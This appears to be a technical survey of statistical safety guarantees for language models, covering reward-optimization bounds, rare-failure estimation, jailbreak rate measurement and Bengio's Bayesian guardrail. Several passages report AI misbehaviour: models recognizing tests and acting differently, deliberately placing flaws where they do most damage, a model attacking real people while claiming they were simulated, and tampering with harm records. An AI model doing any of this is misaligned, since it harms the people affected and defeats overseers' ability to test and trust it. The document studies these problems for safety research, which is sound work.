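Training against a reward model is meant to change the distribution of responses. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) applies the change-of-measure inequality to this case. If the reward under the original model is sub-Gaussian with variance factor $\sigma^2$, training that moves the model by at most $K$ nats can raise the average reward by at most $\sqrt{2\sigma^2K}$. For sub-gamma rewards with scale $c$, the limit is $\sqrt{2\sigma^2K}+cK$. These limits hold for any training algorithm, because they depend only on the distribution of rewards under the original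 model and on $K$.

Mroueh also studies best-of-$n$ sampling, where the system generates $n$ responses and returns the one with the highest reward. Under a mild condition on how responses relate to rewards, this shifts the distribution by at most $\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$ nats. To prove this, Mroueh writes the reward as an increasing function of an exponential variable. For that variable, the divergence between the largest of $n$ draws and a single draw exactly equals the bound. For $n=100$, the shift is at most 3.6 nats, so the average reward can rise by at most $2.69\sigma$. If rewards are normally distributed, it rises by $2.51\sigma$.

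The same inequality also limits how much the rate of harm can rise, but the limit is too loose here. For a harm with a rate of 1 in 10,000, a shift of 3.6 nats allows the rate to rise to 47%. When the shift comes from choosing the best of 100 responses, however, the chosen response can be harmful only if at least one of the 100 is, which happens at most 1% of the time. A developer who knows how the shift arose can therefore get a much tighter bound than one who knows only its size.

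Mroueh also bounds the true improvement when the reward model differs from the true reward by at most $\varepsilon$ on every response. For the best of 100 responses, this error adds at most $1.9\varepsilon$ to the upper limit on improvement. The true reward could still fall, because the result gives only an upper limit.

### When a KL penalty fails

A limit on the KL divergence does not limit the average reward if rewards are heavy-tailed, as in the earlier example. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that for every distribution with a finite mean and a tail heavier than every exponential, there are others with arbitrarily high means and arbitrarily small KL divergences from it.

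The construction raises the probability of exceeding a high level $t$ to $c/t$, which adds at least about $c$ to the mean. The KL divergence from the tested distribution is then roughly $\frac ct\ln\frac{c/t}{P(X>t)}$ nats. For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence shrinks to zero as $t$ grows. The earlier example uses $t=1{,}000{,}000$ and $c=100$.

Kwa and colleagues extend this to language models, assuming that the reward depends only on the finished text. They write the measured reward as true quality plus an error. If quality is light-tailed and the error makes the measured reward heavy-tailed, some models with almost no KL divergence have an enormous measured reward and almost unchanged quality. The theorem shows that such models exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence both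 grow during training.

They also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then quality grows without bound as the KL penalty weakens. The printed proof assumes this conclusion, but it follows directly from independence. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{\text{reward}/\beta}$. This factor is the product of a quality term and an error term, so under independence the error doesn't affect the distribution of quality. As $\beta$ shrinks, the quality term shifts probability toward ever higher quality. The argument requires the exponential moments to be finite for every $\beta$, a somewhat stronger condition than a light tail.

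Independence is essential. Suppose that quality has a standard normal distribution, and that the reward model is exact except for responses with quality between −1 and 1, where its error is normal with standard deviation 2. The error is light-tailed and zero on average, but nearly all extremely high scores come from the mediocre responses. As one selects for higher and higher scores, the average quality approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, which does not affect their point.)

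Evidence for heavy tails in actual reward models is weak. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models and found that their scores were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. Using the highest-reward sequence they found in 1% of responses would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. But they searched only a tiny fraction of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences. A bounded reward would prevent the problem, although a trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to avoid losses beyond the cap.

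Zhang and colleagues, who derived the Rényi limit described earlier, later extended the best-of-$n$ analysis to sub-Weibull rewards, where the average reward can grow like $(\ln n)^{1/\theta}$. For $\theta=1/2$, going from 10 to 1,000 samples can multiply the limit by about 9, compared with about 1.7 for sub-Gaussian rewards.

### Accurate reward models and bad policies

Even with bounded rewards, a reward model that is accurate on its training data can lead to a harmful policy. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025) study which data distributions prevent this. A policy's regret is its shortfall from the best possible policy, on a scale from 0 to 1. They call a data distribution safe if every reward model with an average error of at most $\varepsilon$ on it, as a fraction of the reward's range, leads to a policy that is optimal under that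 model and has regret below a chosen limit $r$.

If the data cover every combination of situation and action, the distribution is safe for a small enough $\varepsilon$. A sufficient condition is

$$\varepsilon\;<\;\frac{c\,r}{\sqrt2}\,\min_{s,a}D(s,a),$$

where $D(s,a)$ is the share of the data with situation $s$ and action $a$, and the constant $c\le1$ depends on the task. The condition is optimal up to a factor of $\sqrt2$. With a million equally common combinations and a regret limit of 10%, the average error has to be below about 0.00000007. A language model can produce far more than a million different responses.

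For a fixed $\varepsilon$, the distribution is unsafe if some policy with regret of at least $r$ uses only combinations that make up less than $\varepsilon$ of the data. A reward model can give those combinations the highest possible reward and be exact on all others. Its average error is below $\varepsilon$, but the bad policy is optimal under that model.

Fluri and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that can answer dangerous questions in many styles, such as different languages or with an emoji in place of every space. If there are 100 styles, at least one makes up no more than 1% of the training data, however the developer collects it. A reward model with an average error of 1% can then rate harmful answers in that style above refusals.

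Penalizing distance from a reference policy does not generally solve the problem. Fluri and colleagues prove that a data distribution is still unsafe if the worst policy's share of the data is below a threshold that depends on the penalty. Their positive result for this case guarantees only that the trained policy is better than the reference policy.

Moving all answers into a style that makes up 1% of the reward model's training data is a shift of 4.6 nats, so a strict limit on divergence from that data would prevent it. But even a shift of 1 nat can raise a reward model's average error from 1% on its training data to as much as 35.7%, as the table above shows.

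These theorems describe the worst reward model that fits the data, however likely or unlikely training is to produce it. Fluri and colleagues leave open how often such errors explain failures in practice. One response is online training, which keeps collecting feedback on the current policy's outputs. The 2025 research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists this as a way to reduce the risk from shift, but notes that the resulting honesty would be imperfect and so not enough for high-stakes uses.

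### Failures that the system chooses

The AISI agenda also raises the possibility that a capable model might control where its few errors fall. Learning theory can at best guarantee that a system is right with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and it usually treats the remaining errors as randomly distributed. Suppose a coding agent inserts a flaw into one in 1,000 programs. Most of the flaws will be in unimportant code if it picks the programs at random, but if it picks them deliberately, all of the flaws could be in the 0.1% of programs where a flaw does the most damage.

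This alone does not violate the i.i.d. assumption. If the choice depends only on the request, and the tests are a random sample of real requests, the limit on the failure rate still holds. But multiplying that rate by the average loss from a flaw no longer gives a valid limit on the risk. The evaluator has to include the stakes in the loss, and 3,000 clean tests then limit the risk only to 0.1% of the maximum loss.

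If many copies of a model act on a common signal, such as a date or a news event, their failures are not independent. They could all fail on the same day, and tests from before that day would not reveal this. AISI suggests averaging many outputs so that no single response has much influence. That could work for answers to a question, but an agent's actions in the world are difficult to average.

### Models that recognize tests

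AISI uses the term "evaluation awareness" for models recognizing a test and changing their behavior as a result. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, December 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

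A model can consider that it might be in a test without concluding that it is, or behaving differently because of it. The figure would also mean less if the model had the same suspicion equally often in real use. But suppose a model misbehaves only when it believes it is not in a test, recognizes 96% of tests, and never mistakes real use for a test. Only about 120 of 3,000 tests could then reveal a failure. If those 120 show no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate in deployment is 2.5% instead of 0.1%. If the model recognizes every test, the results place no limit on that rate.

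In this example, the deployed requests come from a different distribution than the tests, and the model responds to that difference. This can happen even when the tests are independent and identically distributed. Weighting by topic or language cannot correct the problem unless the evaluator also knows which features distinguish the tests from deployed requests.

A model can also treat a real situation as a test. During a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which compromises software that others rely on, against real people unconnected to the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) describes simulations that replicated the situation. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation and gave invalid justifications for this belief. It also often attacked in situations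 where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper therefore recommends treating bad behavior in tests as important evidence even if the model seems to think that nothing is real.

AISI has built a tool that simulates realistic deployment environments to make tests harder to recognize. For rare failures, the simulated sessions would have to resemble real ones extremely closely. Suppose the best possible classifier could correctly label only 51% of sessions in an even mix of tests and real sessions. The total variation distance between the two would still be 2%, so the failure rate in deployment could exceed the tested rate by up to 2 percentage points. That is 20 times the 0.1% upper limit obtained from 3,000 tests without a failure. Evaluators can avoid this gap by scoring a random sample of real sessions after release, but by then users are already exposed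 to the failures.

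## What if the input distribution is specified in full?

An evaluator who writes down the exact distribution of prompts, or who fixes one prompt and uses the model's own output probabilities, can study failures far too rare for ordinary testing. In an example below, estimating a one-in-a-million failure rate to within about 10% takes 900 samples instead of 100 million. But most of these methods produce estimates rather than bounds, and an estimate can be far too low if the evaluator looks for failures in the wrong places. The results also apply only to the specified distribution, which may differ greatly from real use.

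### Conversations drawn from a graph

The simplest way to use a specified distribution is to sample from it. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary et al., 2025) does this for conversations of five queries. Its method, C³LLM, starts from a harmful request and uses language models to write 100 related but less harmful queries. It then links queries with similar meanings in a graph. In one distribution, queries are drawn at random, and each has a 20% chance of being preceded by a jailbreak, a text meant to disable a model's safeguards. In others, the queries follow random paths through the graph. Some of these paths must end close to the harmful request, and some move away from it after a refusal.

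For each of 68 requests about chemical and biological weapons or cybercrime, Wang and colleagues sampled 50 conversations from each distribution. GPT-4o judged the answers, and they then computed a 95% Clopper–Pearson confidence interval for the rate of catastrophic responses. For cybercrime requests with jailbreaks, the median interval was 72% to 94% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0% to 7% for Amazon's Nova Premier. Claude Sonnet 4 had a median interval of 3% to 21% with jailbreaks, but 20% to 47% on paths that ended near the harmful request.

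These bounds limit the failure rate from above and below, provided that the judge is right. Specifying the distribution makes the claim precise and the draws independent, but it doesn't make the bounds tighter. After 50 conversations without a failure, the upper bound is still 7.1%.

The specified distributions exclude most real use, since few users approach a dangerous request in five steps. They don't cover the worst case either, because a determined attacker would choose queries more cleverly than by following a random path.

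### Importance sampling

An evaluator who knows the distribution can do more than sample from it. If it consists of a million equally likely prompts and the model always answers the same prompt in the same way, running every prompt gives the exact failure rate. For larger distributions, the evaluator can choose a different distribution, called the proposal, in which failures are common, and draw prompts from that instead. To correct for the difference, the evaluator multiplies each loss by the weight $p(x)/q(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the probability of prompt $x$ under the specified distribution and $q(x)$ is its probability under the proposal. This works like reweighting tests to match deployment, except that the evaluator knows the weights exactly. The average of the weighted losses is an unbiased estimate of the risk as long as the proposal can produce every failing prompt.

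Suppose one prompt in a million causes a failure. A sample of 900 prompts from the input distribution will almost certainly contain none. Now suppose the evaluator finds a proposal distribution that makes every failing prompt 100,000 times as likely, so 10% of sampled prompts cause a failure. Each failure then has a weight of 0.00001. A sample of 900 contains about 90 failures, which gives an estimate of one in a million with a standard error of about 10%.

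A poor proposal can look just as successful. Suppose English prompts account for only a tenth of the failure rate, and the proposal makes failing English prompts a million times as likely but failing prompts in other languages 100 times rarer. A sample of 900 again contains about 90 failures, but each now has a weight of only 0.000001. The estimate is one in ten million, with an apparent standard error of 10% of that value, and the sample gives no sign that the estimate is a tenth of the true rate. The method is still unbiased because about one run in 123,000 includes a failing prompt in another language, which has a weight of 100 and raises the estimate to 11%.

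| Sampling method | Typical number of failures in 900 prompts | Typical estimate | Prompts needed for a true standard error of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0 | 0 | 100 million |
| Good proposal | 90 | 1 in 1 million | 900 |
| Proposal that neglects other languages | 90 | 1 in 10 million | 9 billion |

Importance sampling gives a valid lower bound on the true rate, even with a poor proposal distribution. The weighted losses are never negative, so by Markov's inequality the estimate has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20 times the true rate. Dividing the estimate by 20 therefore gives a lower bound at 95% confidence.

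An upper bound is harder to get because it requires a limit on the weights. If the evaluator samples from an equal mixture of the proposal and the original distribution, no weight exceeds 2, so the bounds for losses with a known range apply. But with 900 prompts, the upper bound is at least 0.66%, twice what 900 prompts from the original distribution would give if none failed. To get a much lower bound, the evaluator has to know that there are no failures among the prompts the proposal rarely generates.

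### Low-probability estimation

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) define low-probability estimation as estimating how often a model's output has some property when its inputs come from a formally specified distribution and the probability is too small to estimate by random sampling. The property they study is that the model's top choice for the next token (a word or part of a word) is a particular target token. They compare several estimation methods on small models where they could check the answers.

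Two of the methods use importance sampling. The first calculates how much each possible token at each position raises the target's score on average, and makes the helpful tokens more likely. It treats the positions as independent, so it can miss failures that require a combination of tokens. The second takes a random walk through whole prompts, changing one token at a time and favoring prompts that give the target a high score.

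The other two methods, which Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, run the model on ordinary samples, fit a distribution to its internal activations or output scores, and calculate how often the target would score highest under that distribution. They don't need to find a prompt that produces the target. The simpler method fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The other, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits each activation vector into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. Combining every first part with every second part then turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

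Wu and Hilton tested these methods on transformers with one, two and four layers and eight input distributions, such as random hexadecimal strings and random English words. They estimated the true probabilities from 4.3 billion samples and chose targets with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times. (For the rarest targets, even 4.3 billion samples contain only about four hits, so the reference value itself has a standard error of about 50%.)

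Both importance-sampling methods beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition on average. The normal fit was barely better than giving the same estimate for every target. The method that treats positions independently did better than the random walk on smaller models but worse on larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

The scoring penalized underestimates more heavily, with a loss of 6.7 points for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. An estimate of zero would have received an infinite penalty, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other targets. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those probabilities in deployment. They also report that importance sampling often finds no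 triggering prompt for the rarest targets and returns zero, while Quadratic Logit Decomposition tends to overestimate because it assumes that uncorrelated parts are independent, which they may not be.

Activation extrapolation might still be useful where searching is hopeless. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that calculates a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is infeasible, but treating the hash as random gives a good estimate of how likely that hash is.

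The study's setting is much simpler than real use, since its tokens are independent, unlike those in natural text, and its behaviors consist of a single token. Wu and Hilton suggest that evaluators could eventually use a distribution broad enough to include any prompt a model might meet in deployment. This could reveal a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test. But if the broad distribution gives some real prompts only a billionth of their probability in deployment, guaranteeing a real failure rate below 0.1% requires a failure rate below $10^{-12}$ under the broad distribution.

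### Reaching a rare event in stages

Another approach divides a rare event into more common steps. A probability of one in a million is the product of six probabilities of 10%. The evaluator draws 1,000 prompts, keeps the 100 with the highest severity scores, and uses the lowest score among them as the new threshold. The evaluator then makes small random changes to these prompts until there are 1,000 above the threshold. Six such stages use 6,000 samples and give an estimate with a relative standard error of about 23% if the samples within each stage are independent. In practice they are correlated, which increases the error. The estimate can also be far too low if the worst failures lie in a region that the early stages discarded.

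Parulekar and Liu apply this method to a model's activations instead of its prompts. When they penalized over- and underestimates about equally, it beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the one- and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. With much heavier penalties for underestimates, Quadratic Logit Decomposition could do better because it tends to overestimate. The new method also relies on a fitted distribution of activations, so a poor fit can make its estimates too high or too low.

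In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) test models in stages, without access to their internals. They draw a vector from a normal distribution and use the geometry of another model's token representations to turn it into a prompt. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimate how often such prompts cause extremely long or repetitive answers. They test ten open-weight models for both behaviors, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for long answers only.

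The probabilities varied substantially with the model that supplied the geometry. Eshra and colleagues describe their results as controlled reference measures rather than estimates of how common the behavior is in deployment. They are right to be cautious because the method chooses tokens by geometry, without trying to form a meaningful request.

### Rare answers to a fixed prompt

A model that refuses a harmful request once may comply when asked again, because it samples its answers at random. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sampled 10,000 answers to each of the 313 StrongREJECT requests, without jailbreaks. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely token, but 74.0% of the requests had at least one harmful answer among the 10,000 samples. For Olmo 3 7B, the shares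 were 0.3% and 17.9%.

These shares are sensitive to errors by the judge. If a judge wrongly labeled one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer even if the model never gave one. The result for Olmo suggests that the judge makes fewer errors than that on Olmo's answers, but other models' answers may be harder to judge.

To avoid sampling so many answers, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, with an unsafe version of the model as the proposal distribution. They make this version by weakening an internal direction associated with refusal, so it complies more often. Both versions assign a known probability to every answer, and these probabilities determine the weights. To keep the proposal close to the original model, they can mix the two models' token probabilities and switch back to the original after the first few tokens.

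The method matched the estimates from 10,000 plain samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. However, the comparison excluded requests for which the plain samples contained no harmful answer, so it does not test the method on the rarest harms. Some reported estimates are much lower than 10,000 samples could confirm, such as $5\times10^{-12}$ for one request to Phi-4.

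An estimate this low could mean that harm is extremely rare, or that the altered model produces different harmful answers than the original does. Limits on the weights don't settle which is true, because with equal mixing over the first ten tokens, a weight can be as high as 1,024, too high for a useful upper bound.

The specified prompt doesn't cover other wordings of the same request. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For the request to Phi-4, the highest estimate among the rewrites was 0.15%, about 300 million times the original estimate. Direct sampling confirmed that rewrites with high estimates are riskier. In a subset of 100 requests to Llama 3.1 8B, the original wording produced a harmful answer within 100 samples for 11% of requests, and the worst rewrite did so for 61%. This check supports only the high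 estimates.

### Searching the tree of possible answers

Known output probabilities can also give a lower bound that holds with certainty. A language model's possible answers form a tree in which each branch adds one token, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities along its path. If a search finds harmful answers with a total probability of one in ten million, the probability of harm is at least that high. The bound holds however the search chooses its branches, as long as it counts each answer only once.

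Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search this tree for a fixed prompt. They prioritize branches that are likely and whose activations resemble those of harmful answers. They also assume that once an answer has become harmful, nothing added later can make it harmless, so the search can count a whole branch at once. (Their printed algorithm does not remove an answer after counting it in its second phase, so an implementation must add that step to keep the bound valid.)

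With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the search found a lower bound of up to $6\times10^{-7}$ on the probability of a harmful answer when Llama 3.2 3B was asked about the ingredients of an explosive. Plain sampling found no harmful answers and gave an upper limit of 4% to 5%. For a milder question to Phi-4, the lower bound was at most $3\times10^{-14}$. The upper limits were around 26% because 1,000 tokens were enough for only about 12 complete answers.

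Nazeri and colleagues conclude from the harmful answers they found that the model cannot be certified as safe. But unless the sampling method excludes unlikely tokens, a language model gives every possible answer some positive probability, so the existence of a harmful answer is little evidence about its safety. A high lower bound can show that a model is unsafe, but a low one doesn't show that it is safe. These two experiments also labeled answers as harmful based solely on whether they mentioned one of three chemicals, so a refusal that named one would count as harmful. The setup leaves out other prompts and other sampling settings, and the bounds changed by many orders of magnitude with the temperature.

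A search can also give an upper bound, because any harm it hasn't found must be in the unexplored part of the tree. If the harmful answers found so far have a total probability of one in ten million and the complete harmless answers total 30%, the probability of harm is at most 70%. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) uses a partial model of this tree to calculate certified intervals for each input, then reports the share of inputs for which a property holds with at least a given probability. These intervals can be narrow for short, predictable outputs. But a 100-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 80% has a probability of only about $2\times10^{-10}$, so an upper bound for free text will usually stay close to 100%.

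### From small tests to deployment scale

A developer who has tested only 1,000 queries may instead want to know how bad the worst of 100,000 future queries will be. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) extrapolates from each query's elicitation probability, the probability that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behavior. This probability can be informative even if no sampled answer is harmful.

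Their forecast uses extreme-value theory, which describes the largest of many random draws. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest values approaches one of three types. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel type, for a transformed version of the elicitation probability. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. The assumption implies that, for large $n$,

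$$-\ln Q(n)=C\,n^{-k},$$

with constants $C$ and $k$ that they estimate from the ten riskiest test queries.

For example, suppose $Q(100)$ is $10^{-6}$ and $Q(1{,}000)$ is $10^{-5}$. The exponent shrinks from 6 to 5, so each further tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies it by 5/6. The forecast for $Q(100{,}000)$ is then $10^{-3.47}$, or 0.034%. The behavior can also become likely over many queries that each have a low elicitation probability. If 100,000 queries each have a probability of 0.001%, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them produces the behavior.

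Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the value for the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the transformed probabilities, gave a forecast that was too low 72% of the time.

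These estimates have no stated confidence level and can err in either direction. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which understates the chance of getting the same information in any wording. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed 50%. The importance-sampling method of Angell and colleagues could reduce the computation needed for such measurements.

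The forecasts assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution, so they don't account for users who adapt to the model. Even without such a shift, the riskiest test queries may provide no information about a rarer kind of query. Suppose that one query in 100,000 is in an obscure format that always produces a harmful answer. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing none in that format, but 100,000 deployment queries have a 63% chance of containing at least one.

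## Can a prior over explanations replace knowledge of the distribution?

A developer who cannot describe the data distribution can list possible theories of how the data arise and judge each action by the most pessimistic theory that still fits the evidence. The resulting bound on harm covers individual actions and doesn't require i.i.d. data, but it can be badly wrong if the true theory is missing from the list. A 2026 bound instead limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, but it depends on two quantities that nobody can currently compute.

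### A committee of theories

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that checks each action before an AI agent takes it. The paper compares the guardrail to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. If even the most worried member thinks an action is unlikely to cause harm, the correct member must think so too. As data arrive, the committee can ignore members whose theories fit the data badly.

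Each theory $i$ gives a probability $p_i$ for the observations and a probability $h_i$ that the proposed action causes harm. The developer assigns each theory a prior probability $\pi_0(i)$. After $t$ observations, Bayes' rule gives a posterior probability $\pi_t(i)$ proportional to the prior times the probability of those observations under the theory. The list of theories may be countably infinite.

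The central condition is realizability, which means that the true theory, written $*$ below, must be on the list with a positive prior. If it is left out, the bound can be false. A PAC-Bayes bound holds even when its prior doesn't contain the truth, and a poor choice of prior only loosens it.

For i.i.d. data and distinct theories, the posterior probability of the true theory converges to 1. The guardrail picks the theory $c$ with the largest product $\pi_t(c)\,h_c$ and uses its harm probability. Once the true theory has the highest posterior,

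$$\pi_t(*)\,h_c\;\ge\;\pi_t(c)\,h_c\;\ge\;\pi_t(*)\,h_*,$$

so $h_c$ is at least the true harm probability $h_*$. But the theorem doesn't give the number of observations this takes, so a developer cannot tell whether the limit already holds.

The second result drops the i.i.d. assumption and holds from the start. When a new observation $z$ arrives, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{1}{\pi_{t+1}(*)}=\frac{1}{\pi_t(*)}\cdot\frac{\sum_i\pi_t(i)\,p_i(z)}{p_*(z)},$$

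where each $p_i(z)$ may depend on earlier observations. Since $z$ comes from the true theory, the last factor averages at most 1. The inverse posterior therefore behaves like the gambler's wealth in a betting bound, and Ville's inequality applies. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior of the true theory never falls below $\delta\,\pi_0(*)$.

The guardrail can therefore discard every theory with a posterior below a cutoff $\alpha<\delta\,\pi_0(*)$ and use the highest harm probability among the remaining theories as its upper limit. Bengio and colleagues use a slightly more inclusive rule. With probability at least $1-\delta$, this limit holds at all times and for every action, whereas test results alone can only bound an average over many inputs.

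### Three theories of a database

Suppose an agent is about to run a script that deletes old records. Some earlier operations on the database produced warnings, and the developer considers three theories equally probable in advance. The logs show 3 warnings in the first 20 operations and 6 in the first 40.

| Theory | Operations with warnings | Chance that the script causes harm | Posterior after 20 operations | Posterior after 40 operations |
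|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 10% | 0.1% | 46.6% | 46.1% |
| Fragile | 20% | 5% | 50.4% | 53.7% |
| Hazardous | 40% | 50% | 3.0% | 0.2% |

For $\delta=5\%$, the cutoff is just under $0.05/3$, about 1.7%. After 20 operations the hazardous theory is still above it, so the limit on the chance of harm is 50%. After 40 operations only the other two theories remain, and the limit falls to 5%. Averaging over the posterior would give 4.1% after 20 operations, which is far too low if the database is hazardous.

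The cutoff depends on the prior probability of the true theory. The developer doesn't know this probability and has to use a lower bound, which may be tiny for a realistic list of theories. Suppose the prior favors short descriptions and the true theory takes 1,000 bits to write down, so its prior probability is about $2^{-1000}$. If the fragile theory is true and the hazardous one has the same prior probability, ruling out the hazardous theory takes about 7,600 operations, compared with about 45 when each has a prior probability of one third.

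Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a simulated game with ten actions and 1,024 equally likely settings of the unknown rewards. An episode ended in an explosion if a reward exceeded a threshold. With a very low cutoff, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With a cutoff close to 1, explosions were frequent, and the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of actions with a 50% chance of causing one. The 95% guarantee requires a cutoff below 0.00005 in this game.

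Risk also accumulates over many actions, even when the risk of each one is limited. An agent that takes 25 actions, each with an independent 10% chance of causing an explosion, has a 93% chance of causing at least one.

### When the true theory is missing

Suppose the database follows a fourth theory, under which 15% of operations produce warnings and the script has a 90% chance of causing harm. After 1,000 operations with 150 warnings, the fragile theory has a posterior of 98%, and the guardrail reports a limit of 5%. More data would raise that posterior further. Bengio and colleagues note that, for i.i.d. data, the posterior concentrates on the listed theories closest to the truth in KL divergence. But that divergence measures how well a theory predicts warnings, so a theory can score well on it and still be wrong about harm.

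The posterior may also never settle. In their example, a coin is fair, but only two theories have a positive prior, one that the coin favors heads and the other that it favors tails by the same amount. If the theories put the chance of heads at 60% and 40%, 1,000 tosses typically produce about 32 more of one side than of the other. That difference gives odds of about 430,000 to one in favor of one theory, although both are false, and the favored theory will keep changing with further tosses.

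*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned note on the bound, objects that nobody can independently check realizability, the assumption that the list of theories contains an adequate model of the world. It argues that establishing this is the safety problem the bound was supposed to solve. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) partly answers the objection by allowing theories of any length, written in natural language, mathematics or computer code, which should cover every known scientific model. This makes it more plausible that the truth is on the list, but it also gives the truth a very small prior, so the guardrail is slow to rule out alarming theories.

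*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises a different objection, that passive observation cannot identify the correct causal model without further assumptions. A commenter replied that some assumptions are easy to justify, for example that causes precede effects. This problem makes the harm bound overly cautious but doesn't invalidate it. If two causal theories explain the data equally well and both start with probabilities above the cutoff, the guardrail keeps both and uses the more pessimistic one.

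The same reasoning applies to some tampering with evidence. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the system records harm. Their predictions match as long as the records are accurate, so a guardrail with a low enough cutoff keeps both theories. If tampering with the records is harmful under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt. After a successful attempt, however, the data would favor the second theory, which is wrong.

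All of this assumes that somebody can calculate the posterior. In a forum post also titled *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, a coauthor agrees that this is probably the hard part and describes the goal as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* (2024), Bengio argues that more computation can bring neural estimates closer to the true posterior without more data. But even an exact posterior is misleading if the list of explanations leaves out the true one.

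### A bound on what training produces

The 2026 paper examines how likely training is to produce a dangerous approximation of the posterior. Its proposed system, the Scientist AI, contains a predictor that assigns probabilities to statements in ordinary language. The training data label most text as a claim that somebody made, so the predictor has to estimate separately whether the claim is true. A guardrail uses the same predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would increase the probability of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

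A predictor could defeat this guardrail by underestimating harm in many related cases. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of the harm, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by more than a chosen amount compared with never answering. They measure this increase with the exact posterior, which may be wrong about the world.

The theorem sorts predictors into bands of similar training loss and uses two numbers:

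- $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band at initialization, before training starts.
- $C_{\text{bad}}$ is a factor by which training, at any step, at most multiplies the dangerous share of any band.

After any number of training steps $t$,

$$P(\text{the predictor is dangerous})\;\le\;C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}.$$

This holds because the dangerous share of every band is at most $C_{\text{bad}}R_{\text{shell}}$, and the overall probability is a weighted average of these shares. If $R_{\text{shell}}$ is one in a billion and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. Training can move predictors from high-loss to low-loss bands without weakening the bound, which weakens only if training concentrates on the dangerous predictors within a band.

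The proof is short because the assumptions contain most of the conclusion. If 1% of training runs produced a dangerous predictor, the theorem would still be true, but $C_{\text{bad}}$ would have to be at least ten million.

| Ingredient | What the safety argument needs | Status |
|---|---|---|
| $R_{\text{shell}}$ | Dangerous predictors are rare in every loss band at initialization | Argued |
| $C_{\text{bad}}$ | Training does not greatly increase their share in any band | A finite factor is assumed; that it is small is argued |
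| Support | Training produces nothing that had zero probability at initialization | Assumed |
| Product bound | The three conditions above | Proved |
| Ideal posterior | Deploying the exact posterior behind the guardrail is itself safe enough | Assumed, or checked for each deployment |
| Recognition of hazards | The data and prior let the posterior recognize real dangers | Outside the theorem |

The argument for a small $C_{\text{bad}}$ rests on consequence-invariant training, which never rewards or selects a predictor for what happens after its answers are released. This removes any direct incentive to steer the world. Training could still favor dangerous predictors by accident if they share some feature that lowers the loss or makes a predictor easier for training to find.

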